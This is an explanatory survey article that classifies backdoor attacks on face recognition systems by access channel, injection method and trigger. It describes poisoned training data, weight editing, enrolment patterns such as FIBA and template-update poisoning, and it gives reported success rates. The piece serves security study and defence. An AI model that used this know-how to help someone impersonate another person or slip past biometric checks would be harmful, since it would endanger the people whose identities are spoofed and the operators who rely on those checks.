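# Backdoor attacks on face recognition, classified by attack channel, injection method and trigger

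## How face recognition compares faces, and what a backdoor changes

Face recognition software decides whether two images show the same person. Border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, employers use it to open doors, and security services use it to look for wanted people in camera footage or to link two sightings of an unidentified person. Current systems rely on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (weights) that a developer sets by training the network on large collections of photographs.

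A backdoor is a hidden fault that someone plants in such a network. The network works normally until a chosen person or signal appears, and then it makes the error the attacker wants. Outsiders can plant a backdoor because many organisations download training images or finished models, or pay a supplier to do the training. To see what a backdoor changes, it helps to first follow a photograph through a system without one.

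### From photograph to decision

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in whole face recognition systems, describes a typical system as a chain of three neural networks with simpler processing between them. The first network, the detector, takes a 640 by 640 pixel image and returns a box around each face, along with the x and y coordinates of five landmarks such as the eyes. An alignment step then crops the face and shifts, rotates and scales it until the eyes sit at fixed points, a third of the way down the image and at 30% and 70% of its width. This reduces differences in pose that are unrelated to identity.

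The next network, the antispoofer, checks whether the face in front of the camera is live or a photo or video. If the antispoofer rejects the face, the process ends. Otherwise, the feature extractor takes an aligned image of the face, 112 by 112 pixels in three colours (37,632 values), and turns it into a list of 512 numbers called the embedding. Some systems also check image quality, but Le Roux and colleagues regard this check as less relevant where cameras photograph people in uncontrolled surroundings.

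On the employee's first day, the system stores the embedding in a database, a step called enrolment. When she later comes to the door, a new photograph passes through the same steps to produce a second embedding, and a matcher compares it with the stored one. The system can still recognise her if her hair, her expression or the lighting has changed, because the developer has trained the extractor to give similar embeddings to different pictures of one person. The stored embedding is the only part of the system specific to her, so whoever can influence the extractor, or the photograph used for enrolment, can influence every later decision about her.

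### Embedding, similarity and threshold

An embedding is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. Face recognition systems usually ignore the arrow's length and look only at its direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 when a and b point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The system declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold that its operator has set in advance.

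Suppose embeddings have only three numbers, the stored one is (1, 2, 2), and the threshold is 0.6. A new photograph gives (2, 1, 2). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and both arrows have length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89, which is a match. Another visitor's photograph gives (2, 2, −1), which also has length 3. The products add up to 2 + 4 − 2 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the door stays shut. Doubling every number in an embedding would change neither result, because it would double both the sum of the products and the arrow's length.

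Two real photographs of the same person rarely score as high as 0.89. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making a model forget chosen people, shows four pairs of photographs of the same person taken on separate occasions, with similarities between 0.62 and 0.74. Such scores are usable because two strangers tend to score near zero in a 512-dimensional space. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes each person's embeddings as a narrow cone around the origin, and explains that a high-dimensional space holds a huge number of cones that are almost perpendicular to each other. Some pairs still fall on the wrong side of any threshold.

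A face recognition system can match two different people, which is a false acceptance, or fail to match two images of the same person, which is a false rejection. (Standards bodies often call these false matches and false non-matches.) Raising the threshold makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. Operators normally choose a tolerable false acceptance rate, then find the threshold that gives this rate on a set of test pairs. For MobileFaceNet, a compact extractor, Le Roux and colleagues measured a false rejection rate of 7.3% when they allowed one false acceptance per thousand comparisons of different people, and 15.3% at one per ten thousand.

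The best systems reject fewer than 1% of true pairs at a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on whether age-estimation software processes biometric data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a default false acceptance rate of one in a million in its continuing public test of one-to-one matching. At that setting, software that ranked just above the middle of more than 350 entries in March 2026 had a false rejection rate of 1.08% on border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*.

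Measuring a very low false acceptance rate requires a large test. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used benchmark, has 3,000 pairs of different people, so a system with a false acceptance rate of 0.01% would accept 0.3 of them on average. A good score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence about rare errors, including those a backdoor is designed to cause.

### Verification, identification and people the model has never seen

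The door in the example performs verification. The employee presents her badge, and the system compares her face with one stored embedding. Identification is a one-to-many search. The system compares a new image (the probe) with every embedding in a collection (the gallery) and returns the closest if it is close enough. A camera that checks faces against a watchlist works this way. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on releasing similarity scores privately, explains that verification and identification use the same scores. A corrupted extractor therefore affects both.

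A false match is more likely in identification than in verification, because each search compares a face with many others. If comparisons were independent, a false match rate of one in a million per comparison would produce a false match in about one in ten searches of a gallery of 100,000 people.

The distinction between closed-set and open-set recognition matters more for backdoors. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) defines it by whose faces are in the training data. In closed-set recognition, everyone the system will meet is in the training set, so the network can have one output per person. In open-set recognition, the people at the camera are usually absent from the training set. The network has no output for them and can only map their faces to points in a space where distance reflects identity. Identifying someone then means running a verification against each person in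 the gallery.

"Open-set" also has a second meaning. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) call identification open-set when the person at the camera may not be in the gallery, so the system must be able to report that there is no match. They argue that only a fraction of the people a real system sees are enrolled, and found that a simple similarity threshold was not the best way to reject the rest. According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), NIST separately counts false positives, where such a search returns a match for someone who is not enrolled, and misses, where it fails to return someone who is. Below, "open-set" has the meaning Liu and colleagues give it.

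Current systems are open-set because a supplier cannot know whose faces its customers will enrol, and a company does not want to retrain a neural network every time it hires someone. An open-set extractor needs only one photograph to enrol a new person, and the same extractor can serve an airport, a bank and a phone.

Training still uses a fixed list of people. Le Roux and colleagues describe the common method, in which the developer attaches a temporary final layer to the extractor, with one direction in the embedding space for each person in the training data, and trains both together to send each photograph towards the right direction. Matching uses only the extractor, without the temporary layer. A "large margin" loss makes the training task harder. In the version by Liu and colleagues, an embedding counts as correct only if its angle to the right direction, multiplied by a margin m,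 is still smaller than its angle to any other. With m = 2, a face 50 degrees from its own direction and 80 degrees from the nearest other one fails, because twice 50 is more than 80. As a result, each person's embeddings form a tight cone, well separated from the others, and this tightness carries over to people outside the training set. Öztürk and colleagues point out that deleting a person's images and retraining therefore does not stop the model from recognising that person.

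An attacker corrupting a closed-set classifier can target an existing output, such as "employee 12". An open-set extractor has no such output, and the victim may not enrol until long after the attack, so the attacker has to change where the extractor places faces in the embedding space. Le Roux et al. and Zehavi et al. both observe that most earlier research attacked closed-set classifiers, so the high success rates it reported may not carry over to the systems now in use.

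### What a backdoor changes

In the three-number example, the visitor with the embedding (2, 2, −1) scored 0.44 and stayed outside. Suppose someone has tampered with the extractor so that a certain pair of glasses changes the last entry from −1 to 1. With the glasses on, the visitor's embedding is (2, 2, 1), its similarity to the employee's stored embedding is 0.89, and the door opens. The threshold, the database and the matcher have not changed. The glasses are the trigger, the thing in the input that activates the backdoor. A trigger can also be a pattern edited into the image, a facial feature, or the identity of a particular person who wears nothing special. Attacks differ in where the attacker gets access, how the backdoor enters the model and what triggers it. They can also target the detector or the antispoofer instead of the extractor.

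Researchers evaluate a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's benign accuracy. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged benign accuracy. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), one of the earliest papers on the subject, used both measures and added the requirement that a wrong trigger that resembles the real one should succeed 0% of the time. If the trigger is a pair of glasses, for example, an innocent person wearing a similar pair might otherwise set off the backdoor and expose it.

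These definitions come from classifiers and must be adapted for open-set systems. For an extractor, Le Roux and colleagues count how many pairs of different people match when both carry the trigger. For an antispoofer, they count the fake faces with a trigger that pass as live. Zehavi and colleagues, whose backdoors are triggered by identity, count how often the model errs on images of the chosen people. A 98% success rate can therefore mean different things, so comparing two such rates requires knowing what each study counted as an attempt.

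A model's owner cannot detect a backdoor from test accuracy alone, because the backdoor leaves benign accuracy unchanged. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, and probably no pictures of the attacker's chosen people, so a backdoored model passes it like a clean one. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) contrasts this with conventional data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to make a model worse in general. The owner can notice that damage by testing the model.

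### Two other attacks that look similar

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for a weakness the model already has, typically by querying it many times and adjusting the image or a printed pattern after each answer. Li and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger beforehand and so needs no search when using it. However, a backdoor attacker does need access to some stage of the model's production. The two attacks can look the same to an observer, especially when one adversarial pattern works on many faces. One of the attacks that Le Roux and colleagues tested uses a mask with such a pattern, which makes a clean extractor produce similar embeddings for different wearers. The mask has the same effect as a backdoor, but inspecting the model would reveal nothing because nobody has changed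 it.

NIST (2025) defines the category slightly differently, describing backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, since the attacker must put the pattern into both. That description fits the glasses example but not the backdoors of Zehavi and colleagues, who edit a finished model's weights without touching the training data and rely on natural photographs of the chosen people. Checking whether someone has altered the model is therefore the more dependable way to tell a backdoor from other attacks.

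A presentation attack happens at the camera. The international standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers only attacks at the capture device. In a lecture on that standard, Busch (2024) divides the attackers into impostors, who want the system to take them for someone else, and concealers, who want it not to recognise them. The classic case is holding up a printed photograph of an employee, which antispoofers are designed to detect. The model is again untouched, and the attacker needs a likeness of the victim. Someone who triggers a backdoor with glasses also presents something to a camera, so one event can involve both a presentation and a backdoor. But the face behind the glasses is live and need not resemble the victim.

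### The two harms

Busch's division also applies to backdoors. An attacker can use one to make the system mistake one person for another (a false acceptance) or fail to recognise a person (a false rejection), but only for chosen people.

Whether an attacker wants a false match (impersonation) or a missed match depends on what the system is for. At a border gate, a match lets the traveller through, and Zehavi and colleagues give the example of someone using another person's passport. On a watchlist, a match leads to arrest, so a wanted person would want the airport's cameras to miss them. Zehavi and colleagues also describe subtler uses. A system that links sightings from street cameras could lose track of one person, or could attribute someone else's movements to that person and give them a false alibi. The evidence on the two harms is uneven because Zehavi and colleagues tested both, while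 Le Roux and colleagues, who have the most extensive measurements on complete systems, tested only impersonation.

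## Three questions that classify a backdoor attack

If a pair of glasses makes a face recognition system mistake the wearer for an employee, several attackers could be responsible. A company that sells face photographs may have put altered pictures into the training set, a contractor hired to train the extractor may have added them, or someone may have changed the finished model's weights before passing it on. The attack would look the same at the door in each case, but the employer would have to check a different supplier and look for different evidence.

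Three questions separate these cases. Where did the attacker have access (the attack channel)? How did the attacker put the backdoor into the model (the injection method)? What is the trigger, and how does it reach the model (the trigger method)?

### The main answers

Attack channels correspond to stages in a model's life. An attacker may supply training images, run the training, handle the finished weights or take part in enrolment. Once the system is running, someone who can alter a device's memory can change the weights stored there. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs to change only a single bit.

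The most common injection method is poisoning, in which the attacker alters some training images so that the network learns to respond to the trigger while still doing its normal task. In poison-label poisoning the attacker also changes the labels, for example by adding glasses to photographs of many people and labelling them all as the employee. In clean-label poisoning the attacker adds glasses only to photographs of the employee, so every label is correct and checking for mislabelled pictures doesn't reveal the attack. An attacker who runs the training can also change the loss, the formula that scores the network's mistakes. Someone with the finished model can edit its weights directly, as Zehavi and colleagues do in "weight surgery", which changes only the last layer and involves no training.

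An attacker can edit a trigger into the image, show it to the camera, or rely on something already present in the face. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) describes two settings where this matters. On a dating site people upload their own pictures, so an attacker can apply an ageing or make-up filter from a phone app. At an automated border gate the attacker cannot edit the picture and may have to take off any glasses, so *FaceHack* uses facial expressions such as a smile as triggers. A smile is a borderline case because it needs no accessory but the attacker still has to make it on purpose. The backdoors of Zehavi and colleagues respond to a person's identity, so that person's face alone triggers them.

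The trigger method describes how the attacker uses the backdoor, which may differ from how the trigger got into the training images. Le Roux and colleagues took 20 photographs of a beige sticky note and pasted the note digitally onto training faces. When they pasted it onto test faces too, the extractor made the intended error every time. When people held a real note in front of a camera, the attack succeeded in about 70% of comparisons between pictures taken on the same day. (The lower figure is for a whole system, so it also includes faces that the detector or antispoofer stopped.)

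### Six attacks compared

Some attackers target a network other than the extractor. *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (2022) describes a backdoored antispoofer that accepts a replayed video as a live person if the video's colours vary over time in a particular way. In Le Roux and colleagues' landmark shift attack, the face detector misplaces the eyes and other landmarks, so the alignment step produces a crooked face.

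Other attackers don't alter any network. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an enrolment attack called FIBA, which uses the patterned mask mentioned earlier. An insider enrols while wearing the mask, and anyone who later wears the pattern can pass as the insider.

| Attack | Attack channel | Injection method | Trigger and how it reaches the model | Attacker's aim |
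|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory (Chen and colleagues) | Training data | Poisoning, labels changed | Glasses, edited in or worn | Pass as a chosen person |
| Smile (Sarkar and colleagues) | Outsourced training | Poisoning, labels changed | Expression, present in the face | Pass as a chosen person |
| Replayed video (*A temporal chrominance trigger*) | Training data | Poisoning, labels correct | Colour variation, inside the video | Pass a video off as a live person |
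| Landmark shift (Le Roux and colleagues) | Training data or outsourced training | Poisoning, landmark positions changed | Pattern, edited in or printed on paper | Pass as an enrolled accomplice |
| Weight surgery (Zehavi and colleagues) | Finished model | Editing the last layer's weights | Identity, present in the face | Hide a person, or make two people match |
| FIBA (*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities*) | Enrolment | None, the model is unchanged | Mask pattern, worn | Pass as an enrolled accomplice |

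Each column matters for a different precaution. A rule against accessories would stop someone wearing the glasses or the mask, but not the smile attack or weight surgery. Checking the labels of training images might expose the accessory attack. It would not help a customer against the smile attack if the contractor keeps the images, and it would not expose the replayed video attack because the labels there are correct.

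FIBA is a borderline case. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* calls it a backdoor attack that starts at enrolment, while Le Roux and colleagues class it as an enrolled adversarial example. The second description is better because the attack does not alter the model.

### How earlier classifications divide the field

The three-way division combines distinctions that earlier authors drew separately or merged. Some focused on the attacker's access. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors in the model supply chain, assumes an attacker who can freely modify the training procedure. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* lists six "attack surfaces", including poisoned code, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative learning and tampering after deployment. These are mostly attack channels, but the review places clean-label poisoning, an injection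 method, under data collection.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, classify attacks more simply, by whether the attacker fully controls the training. An attacker with full control trains the model and can change the data, the loss and every setting, so the customer can only test the finished model. The overview leaves out weight surgery, in which the attacker changes the weights after training, because it is less common.

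Later papers do have a category for it. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) divides attacks into those that poison the data, those that poison the data and interfere with the training, and those that modify the model directly. *IBD-PSC* (2024), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, uses almost the same three groups. But the first paper presents them as ways of conducting an attack, while *IBD-PSC* presents them as levels of attacker capability. The same list can classify both methods and capabilities only if each kind of access corresponds to one method. That assumption fails for an attacker who obtains a finished model and then trains it further on poisoned images.

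*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, divides attackers into only two categories, those who control the training data and those who control both the data and the training. It treats federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data, as a special setting of the second category. A malicious participant controls local data and can influence a local model, but does not run the training as a whole.

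For face recognition, *FaceHack* has the most detailed early list of injection methods. Sarkar and colleagues compare 16 earlier papers on backdoors in general and distinguish seven methods:

- poisoning the training data
- hijacking neurons, by building a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons
- adversarial training, which optimises two opposing goals at once
- perturbing the weights
- passing a backdoor from a "teacher" model to a "student" model that a developer builds from it
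- attacking the loss function
- designing the backdoor to survive pruning, a defence that removes little-used neurons

Twelve of the 16 papers use poisoning, three of them together with another method. The list mixes different kinds of category, since passing a backdoor from a teacher model to a student model is both a route into the victim's model and a way of altering it, and the pruning entry is named after the defence it evades. The comparison has several rows for the trigger, such as its size and whether it changes from image to image, but none for the attacker's access. Sarkar and colleagues cover access separately, with one case of fully outsourced training and one of transfer learning, where a developer adapts an existing model.

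*A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses* (2024), which Le Roux also led, covers attacks demonstrated on face recognition networks. Its abstract describes an attacker who manipulates a network's "training or deployment" and names outsourced training and hosting as sources of risk. This divides attacks by stage, which helps classify them by channel more than by injection method or trigger.

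Le Roux and colleagues are more specific in their later study of whole systems. Their attacker aims to impersonate someone and has two possible routes during training, "data poisoning" and "model outsourcing". When the system is in use, the attacker can also have an insider enrol while wearing the trigger. Data poisoning is an injection method and model outsourcing is a channel, but the two overlap because the outsourced trainer also uses poisoned data. Le Roux and colleagues then arrange 15 attack cases by trigger and by the network under attack.

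Abbasi and colleagues cover computer vision as a whole and separate more dimensions than anyone above, including the injection stage, the type of trigger, the labels, the way the network represents the backdoor, and the task. They call these dimensions "often orthogonal", meaning that one often does not determine another. Their injection stages are poisoning the data, modifying the model and "inference-time injection", where the attacker adds the trigger while the model is in use. These stages overlap because every attack that depends on an added trigger includes the last one. Their survey lists one attack, which generates a new trigger for each image, under both poisoning and inference-time injection. Classifying the injection method and the trigger method separately removes this double entry, because poisoning the training data is the injection method and later editing a trigger into each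 image is the trigger method.

Zehavi and colleagues come closest to asking all three questions. They distinguish backdoors by the inputs they affect and by the attacker's resources and access, then discuss poisoning and weight manipulation separately. They use these distinctions to explain what is new in their own attack, but do not present them as a formal scheme.

### Which combinations are possible

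The three answers depend on each other. For example, an attacker can use only some of the 12 pairings of four channels (supplying images, running the training, holding the finished weights and enrolling people) with three injection methods (poisoning, changing the loss and editing weights).

An image supplier can only poison the training data. A contractor who runs the training can use all three methods, because the contractor also delivers the weights. Someone who holds the finished weights can also use all three, by editing them or training the model further with any images and any loss. Le Roux and colleagues produced their backdoored extractors by training clean ones for 70 more passes through a partly poisoned training set. Someone with access only to enrolment cannot alter the model. Seven of the 12 combinations of channel and method are therefore possible.

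If the evidence points to edited weights, an investigator can rule out a supplier who delivered only images. Poisoned images are less informative, because the contractor could have added them as easily as the supplier.

If the customer labels the pictures, the supplier cannot change the labels and has to use clean-label poisoning. The attack in *A temporal chrominance trigger* fits this situation. An honest trainer chooses the network, the algorithm and the settings, and the attacker has to get altered videos past anyone who examines the data.

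The injection method also restricts the trigger. An attacker who poisons the training data can choose almost any trigger that can appear in training pictures, but one who hijacks neurons computes the trigger from the model and has to accept whatever pattern results. Sarkar and colleagues cite this restriction as a reason to prefer plain poisoning.

Weight surgery is particularly suited to backdoors triggered by a person's identity. One person's pictures lie close together in the embedding space, so an edit to the last layer can act on the region they occupy. Pictures of different people wearing the same glasses are probably scattered across the space, which leaves no common region for the edit to act on.

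Presenting the trigger may require access beyond what was needed to implant the backdoor. Unnervik's (2024) thesis on backdoors in face recognition maps a typical system as a series of numbered points, from the physical world through the camera and the extractor to the database. To alter an image after the camera has taken it, an attacker must be able to insert data into the connection behind the camera. A person at a border gate normally can't do this, even if an accomplice trained the model, so a digitally edited trigger that works in a laboratory can be useless there. On the dating site, users supply the image files, so an edited trigger needs no special access.

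Some attacks need two channels. Abbasi and colleagues describe models trained to behave normally until someone flips one bit in the memory of the device running them. The attacker needs access to both the training and the device, so neither inspecting the delivered model nor protecting the device covers the whole attack.

### What the three answers leave out

Two attacks can have the same channel, injection method and trigger method but cause opposite errors. Zehavi and colleagues define two backdoors in which the attacker edits the model's last layer and the trigger is a person's identity. A "shattered class" stops the model from matching two images of a chosen person, causing false rejections, while "merged classes" make it match images of two chosen people, causing false acceptances. The table therefore needs a separate column for the attacker's aim.

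The classification also leaves out which network the attacker altered, which can change what the trigger has to do. In the replayed-video attack, the video must fool the antispoofer and then still be recognised as the person it shows. *A temporal chrominance trigger* explicitly requires this and measures recognition accuracy on triggered videos as well as the attack success rate. An accessory that unlocks an identity through the extractor must instead override the wearer's own identity.

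The channel only partly determines what the attacker knows. A trainer knows everything about the training, as Guo, Tondi and Barni point out, but an image supplier may or may not know what network the customer uses. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) concerns a "black-box" attacker, who does not know the target model's internal workings. Someone at an enrolment desk may not know them either. Le Roux and colleagues tested this case with FIBA and found that a mask pattern computed on four extractors still worked against a fifth. Zehavi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights but does not know who will later enrol.

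Finally, the three answers do not show whether the attacker needs an enrolled accomplice. In an all-to-one attack, the system matches anyone who shows the trigger to one identity. If the target is an extractor used on people who were not in its training data, an insider must usually enrol first while wearing the trigger, because the backdoor maps every triggered face to a region of the embedding space that contains no ordinary employee's embedding. A master face attack is designed to avoid this step by making one triggered face match many people who enrolled normally.

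Le Roux and colleagues poisoned extractors for master face attacks and tested them with and without an accomplice. Without one, the attack success rate never exceeded 15.2%. When both faces in a comparison carried the trigger, as they would with an accomplice, the extractors trained on changed labels reached between 95.5% and 100%. The channel, injection method and trigger were the same in both tests, so for these extractors the attack's success depended almost entirely on whether an attacker could get someone enrolled with the trigger.

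## Attack channels: where the attacker gets access

Several organisations usually handle a face recognition system before its first user enrols. *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) gives a typical example. One institution collects face pictures from web pages, labels them with an existing face recognition model and puts them online. Another downloads the pictures, trains a model on them and publishes the model. A third downloads the model, runs some performance tests and deploys it. The third institution can do little to check what the other two did. It also opens further attack channels when it chooses a machine to run the model, enrols its staff and lets the system update their stored references.

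### Training images

Anyone who collects, labels, publishes or hosts training images can tamper with them. They can see the images and labels but not the network, loss function or training settings, and they may not know who will use the images. Their only injection method is poisoning the training data.

A supplier of training pictures can falsify different annotations depending on the network being trained. Le Roux and colleagues mention identities for an extractor, live-or-fake labels for an antispoofer and face boxes for a detector. An attacker who only posts photographs that a web crawler collects has less control. In Unnervik's example, the collecting institution's software assigns the labels, so this attacker is limited to clean-label poisoning.

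Le Roux and colleagues recently showed that an image supplier can plant an all-to-one backdoor in a modern open-set extractor using only poisoned pictures. The only earlier attack they found also changed the training loss, which a supplier cannot do. A company that trains its own extractor on purchased pictures is therefore exposed too.

### Outsourced training and downloaded models

A contractor who trains the model can see and change the training images, the network and the loss, and can also change the finished weights. Unnervik points out that a cloud platform used for training could interfere in the same way. The contractor may also run the tests that the customer relies on, but does not normally decide who enrols later, what threshold the operator sets or whether a guard tells visitors to take off their glasses.

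Full control of training does not guarantee a better attack. Le Roux and colleagues needed it for only one of their attacks, a master face attack with correct labels. They added a loss term that pulled the embeddings of triggered faces towards those of ordinary faces. Like their other master face attacks, this one rarely worked without an accomplice.

The attacker may be the publisher of a downloaded model or the website that hosts it, which could replace a sound model with an altered one. Someone who alters another developer's model may have none of the original training pictures, but can still edit the weights or train the model further. Popular models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, have tens of millions of downloads, so one altered file could reach many customers.

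Unnervik considers receiving only a finished model the most common situation for customers, and the one in which backdoors are hardest to detect. Customers can then assume almost nothing about how an attacker might have made the backdoor or what the trigger looks like.

### The machine that runs the model

Companies also commonly pay others to host their models, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses*. Unless the customer has special protections, a hosting company or an intruder on its servers can read and replace the weights, the incoming pictures and the stored embeddings. This attacker cannot reach the original training data, but can edit the weights or substitute a model that was backdoored elsewhere.

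An attacker with this much access seldom needs a backdoor. Anyone who can write to the database can replace an employee's embedding with their own, and anyone who controls the matcher can make it report a match. A backdoor in the weights might last longer, because it would survive an inspection of the database and the matching software. The owner could still find it by comparing the weights file with the copy the supplier delivered, if that copy was clean.

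Phones are harder to access. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, in *Biometric Backdoors*, note that Apple's Face ID keeps its stored references in a protected part of the phone, and they assume that an attacker cannot access the phone's neural network either. An attacker might get around such protections through hardware faults that flip bits in memory.

### Enrolment

An employee enrolling in a face recognition system controls one picture, and she may be able to choose how she looks in it. She cannot change the model's weights, the threshold or anyone else's record, and she does not need to know anything about the model. Survey answers in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* suggest that many people enrol by uploading a picture or having a device photograph them, rarely with supervision.

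FIBA, that paper's enrolment attack, exploits this. In the paper's example, a student enrols in a university's system while wearing the printed pattern, then sells the pattern to others who want to get in.

The attack works because extractors depend heavily on a small part of the face. In a test on 1,000 pairs of pictures of different people, with the same region covered in both pictures, covering the eyes and nose made the extractor's outputs for the two people much more similar. Covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. FIBA covers such a region with new printed features, which all wearers share.

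Comparing FIBA with an ordinary adversarial pattern shows what the poisoned enrolment adds. Let f be the extractor, x the attacker's face, v the insider's face and p the pattern, with "+ p" meaning that the person wears it. The two attacks try to make different similarities high:

ordinary adversarial pattern: cos(f(x + p), f(v))

FIBA: cos(f(x + p), f(v + p))

In the first case, the pattern must make a stranger's embedding match that of an ordinary picture of the insider. In the second, both pictures contain the pattern, so it only has to outweigh the rest of the two faces. The researchers computed both kinds of pattern on one extractor and tested them on another, using photographs from a collection with large age differences. The ordinary pattern succeeded in 0.2% of attempts and FIBA in 97.8%.

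FIBA also needs no pictures of the future attackers. An earlier enrolment attack, UniID, builds the insider's disguise from the attackers' own faces. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities* reports that UniID's success falls almost to zero with ten attackers.

The researchers computed patterns for five insiders on one extractor, MobileFace, and added them digitally to 500 pictures of other people. With a threshold of 0.35, every attempt against MobileFace succeeded. Against five extractors that the attacker had not used, patterns from high-quality celebrity photographs succeeded between 92% and almost 100% of the time. Patterns from poorer photographs succeeded less often, with a low of 52% in one combination.

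The researchers tested the attack on five commercial interfaces, which are online services that compare pictures sent by customers. They could not see the services' models, so they computed the pattern on several public extractors at once. They first used digitally edited pictures, then recruited five people as insiders and five as attackers, giving 25 insider-attacker pairs.

| Service | Pattern edited into both pictures | Edited at enrolment, worn by the attacker | Worn by both people |
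|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

The results differ much more between vendors than between edited and worn enrolment patterns. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities* suggests that Huawei and Tencent may have used more robust models or some way of detecting the pattern, but this is a guess. The results apply only to the versions tested, and Alibaba's dates from December 2019.

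The paper reports that FIBA's success rate stayed above 95% in different lighting and above 85% at camera angles of up to 20 degrees. These two tests are weaker evidence than the trials with volunteers, because the researchers pasted the printed pattern onto photographs and then changed the brightness and angle with software.

The researchers also tested three face recognition terminals, all of which check for live faces. Five volunteers each tried to pass as each of five insiders, and could adjust the position of the pattern up to three times. Of the 25 pairs, 13 succeeded on the first device, 25 on the second and 5 on the third. (The paper gives the first result as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%.) When the volunteers also wore ordinary face masks, which the devices are said to support, all 25 pairs succeeded on every device.

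This is probably because a face mask hides most of the features that still distinguish the attacker from the insider. The paper reports no trial with face masks alone, so it is hard to tell how much the pattern contributed. However, an attempt counted as a success only if the device identified the attacker as the right insider, which rules out some accidental matches. The 25 pairs involve only five attackers, so they are far from 25 independent tests.

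An antispoofer, which checks for a live face, can greatly reduce an attack's survival rate. In one complete system that Le Roux and colleagues tested, FIBA's survival rate was 23.6%, mostly because the antispoofer rejected the pattern.

FIBA tried to defend an extractor by training it to separate faces that share a disturbance. The similarity between pattern wearers fell at first, but then the extractor became worse at recognising ordinary faces and the similarity rose again. FIBA also suggests procedural measures, such as looking for printed patterns at enrolment, asking people to remove face masks and requiring a PIN as well as a face.

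### Updating stored references

People's appearance changes with age, beards and glasses, so some systems add new pictures to a person's stored references after enrolment. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Face ID did this after a successful login if the picture was good enough, and also after a failed login if the user promptly entered the correct passcode. Microsoft's Windows Hello asked for a PIN or password before any update.

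An attacker who can stand in front of the camera can exploit updates that need no PIN. In the main version of the attack, she knows the extractor and the update rule and has one photograph of the victim. She has not seen the stored references and cannot change them directly.

The attacker puts on glasses with a coloured pattern that moves her embedding just close enough to the victim's for the system to accept her. The system stores the picture of her in the glasses as a new reference, so it then accepts faces slightly closer to hers. She repeats the process with glasses that disguise her less each time, until the system accepts her bare face while still accepting the victim.

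How long this takes depends on how the matcher uses the references. Suppose embeddings lie on a line, the victim's ten references are all at 0, the attacker's undisguised face is at 1.5, and the system accepts anything within a distance of 1. If the matcher measures the distance to the closest reference, a single disguised picture at 1 extends the limit to 2, and the system accepts the attacker's undisguised face. If it measures the distance to the average of all references, the same picture moves the average only to 1/11 and the limit to about 1.09. An attacker who places each new picture exactly at the current limit then needs seven pictures to be accepted undisguised.

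Lovisotto and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. They enrolled each victim with ten pictures and counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The attempts below include rejected ones, and the ranges cover three extractors.

| How the matcher uses the references | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
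|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to their average | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the closest one | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A small classifier trained on them | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

These figures weight all references equally. When the average gave more weight to recent references, between 55% and 86% of attacks succeeded by the third attempt.

The victim would probably not notice the attack, because the rate of false rejections hardly changed. In earlier research, the system discarded old references as it added new ones, and after ten poisoned updates it rejected the victim more than 90% of the time. A victim rejected that often would soon enrol again, and the attacker would lose access.

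An attacker who does not know the extractor succeeds much less often. When Lovisotto and colleagues designed the glasses on one extractor and used them against another, between 5% and 30% of attacks succeeded after ten attempts. Most failures occurred because the system never accepted the disguised pictures. The attacker still had some help, because the researchers had used the target system to fit the rule for choosing which glasses to try.

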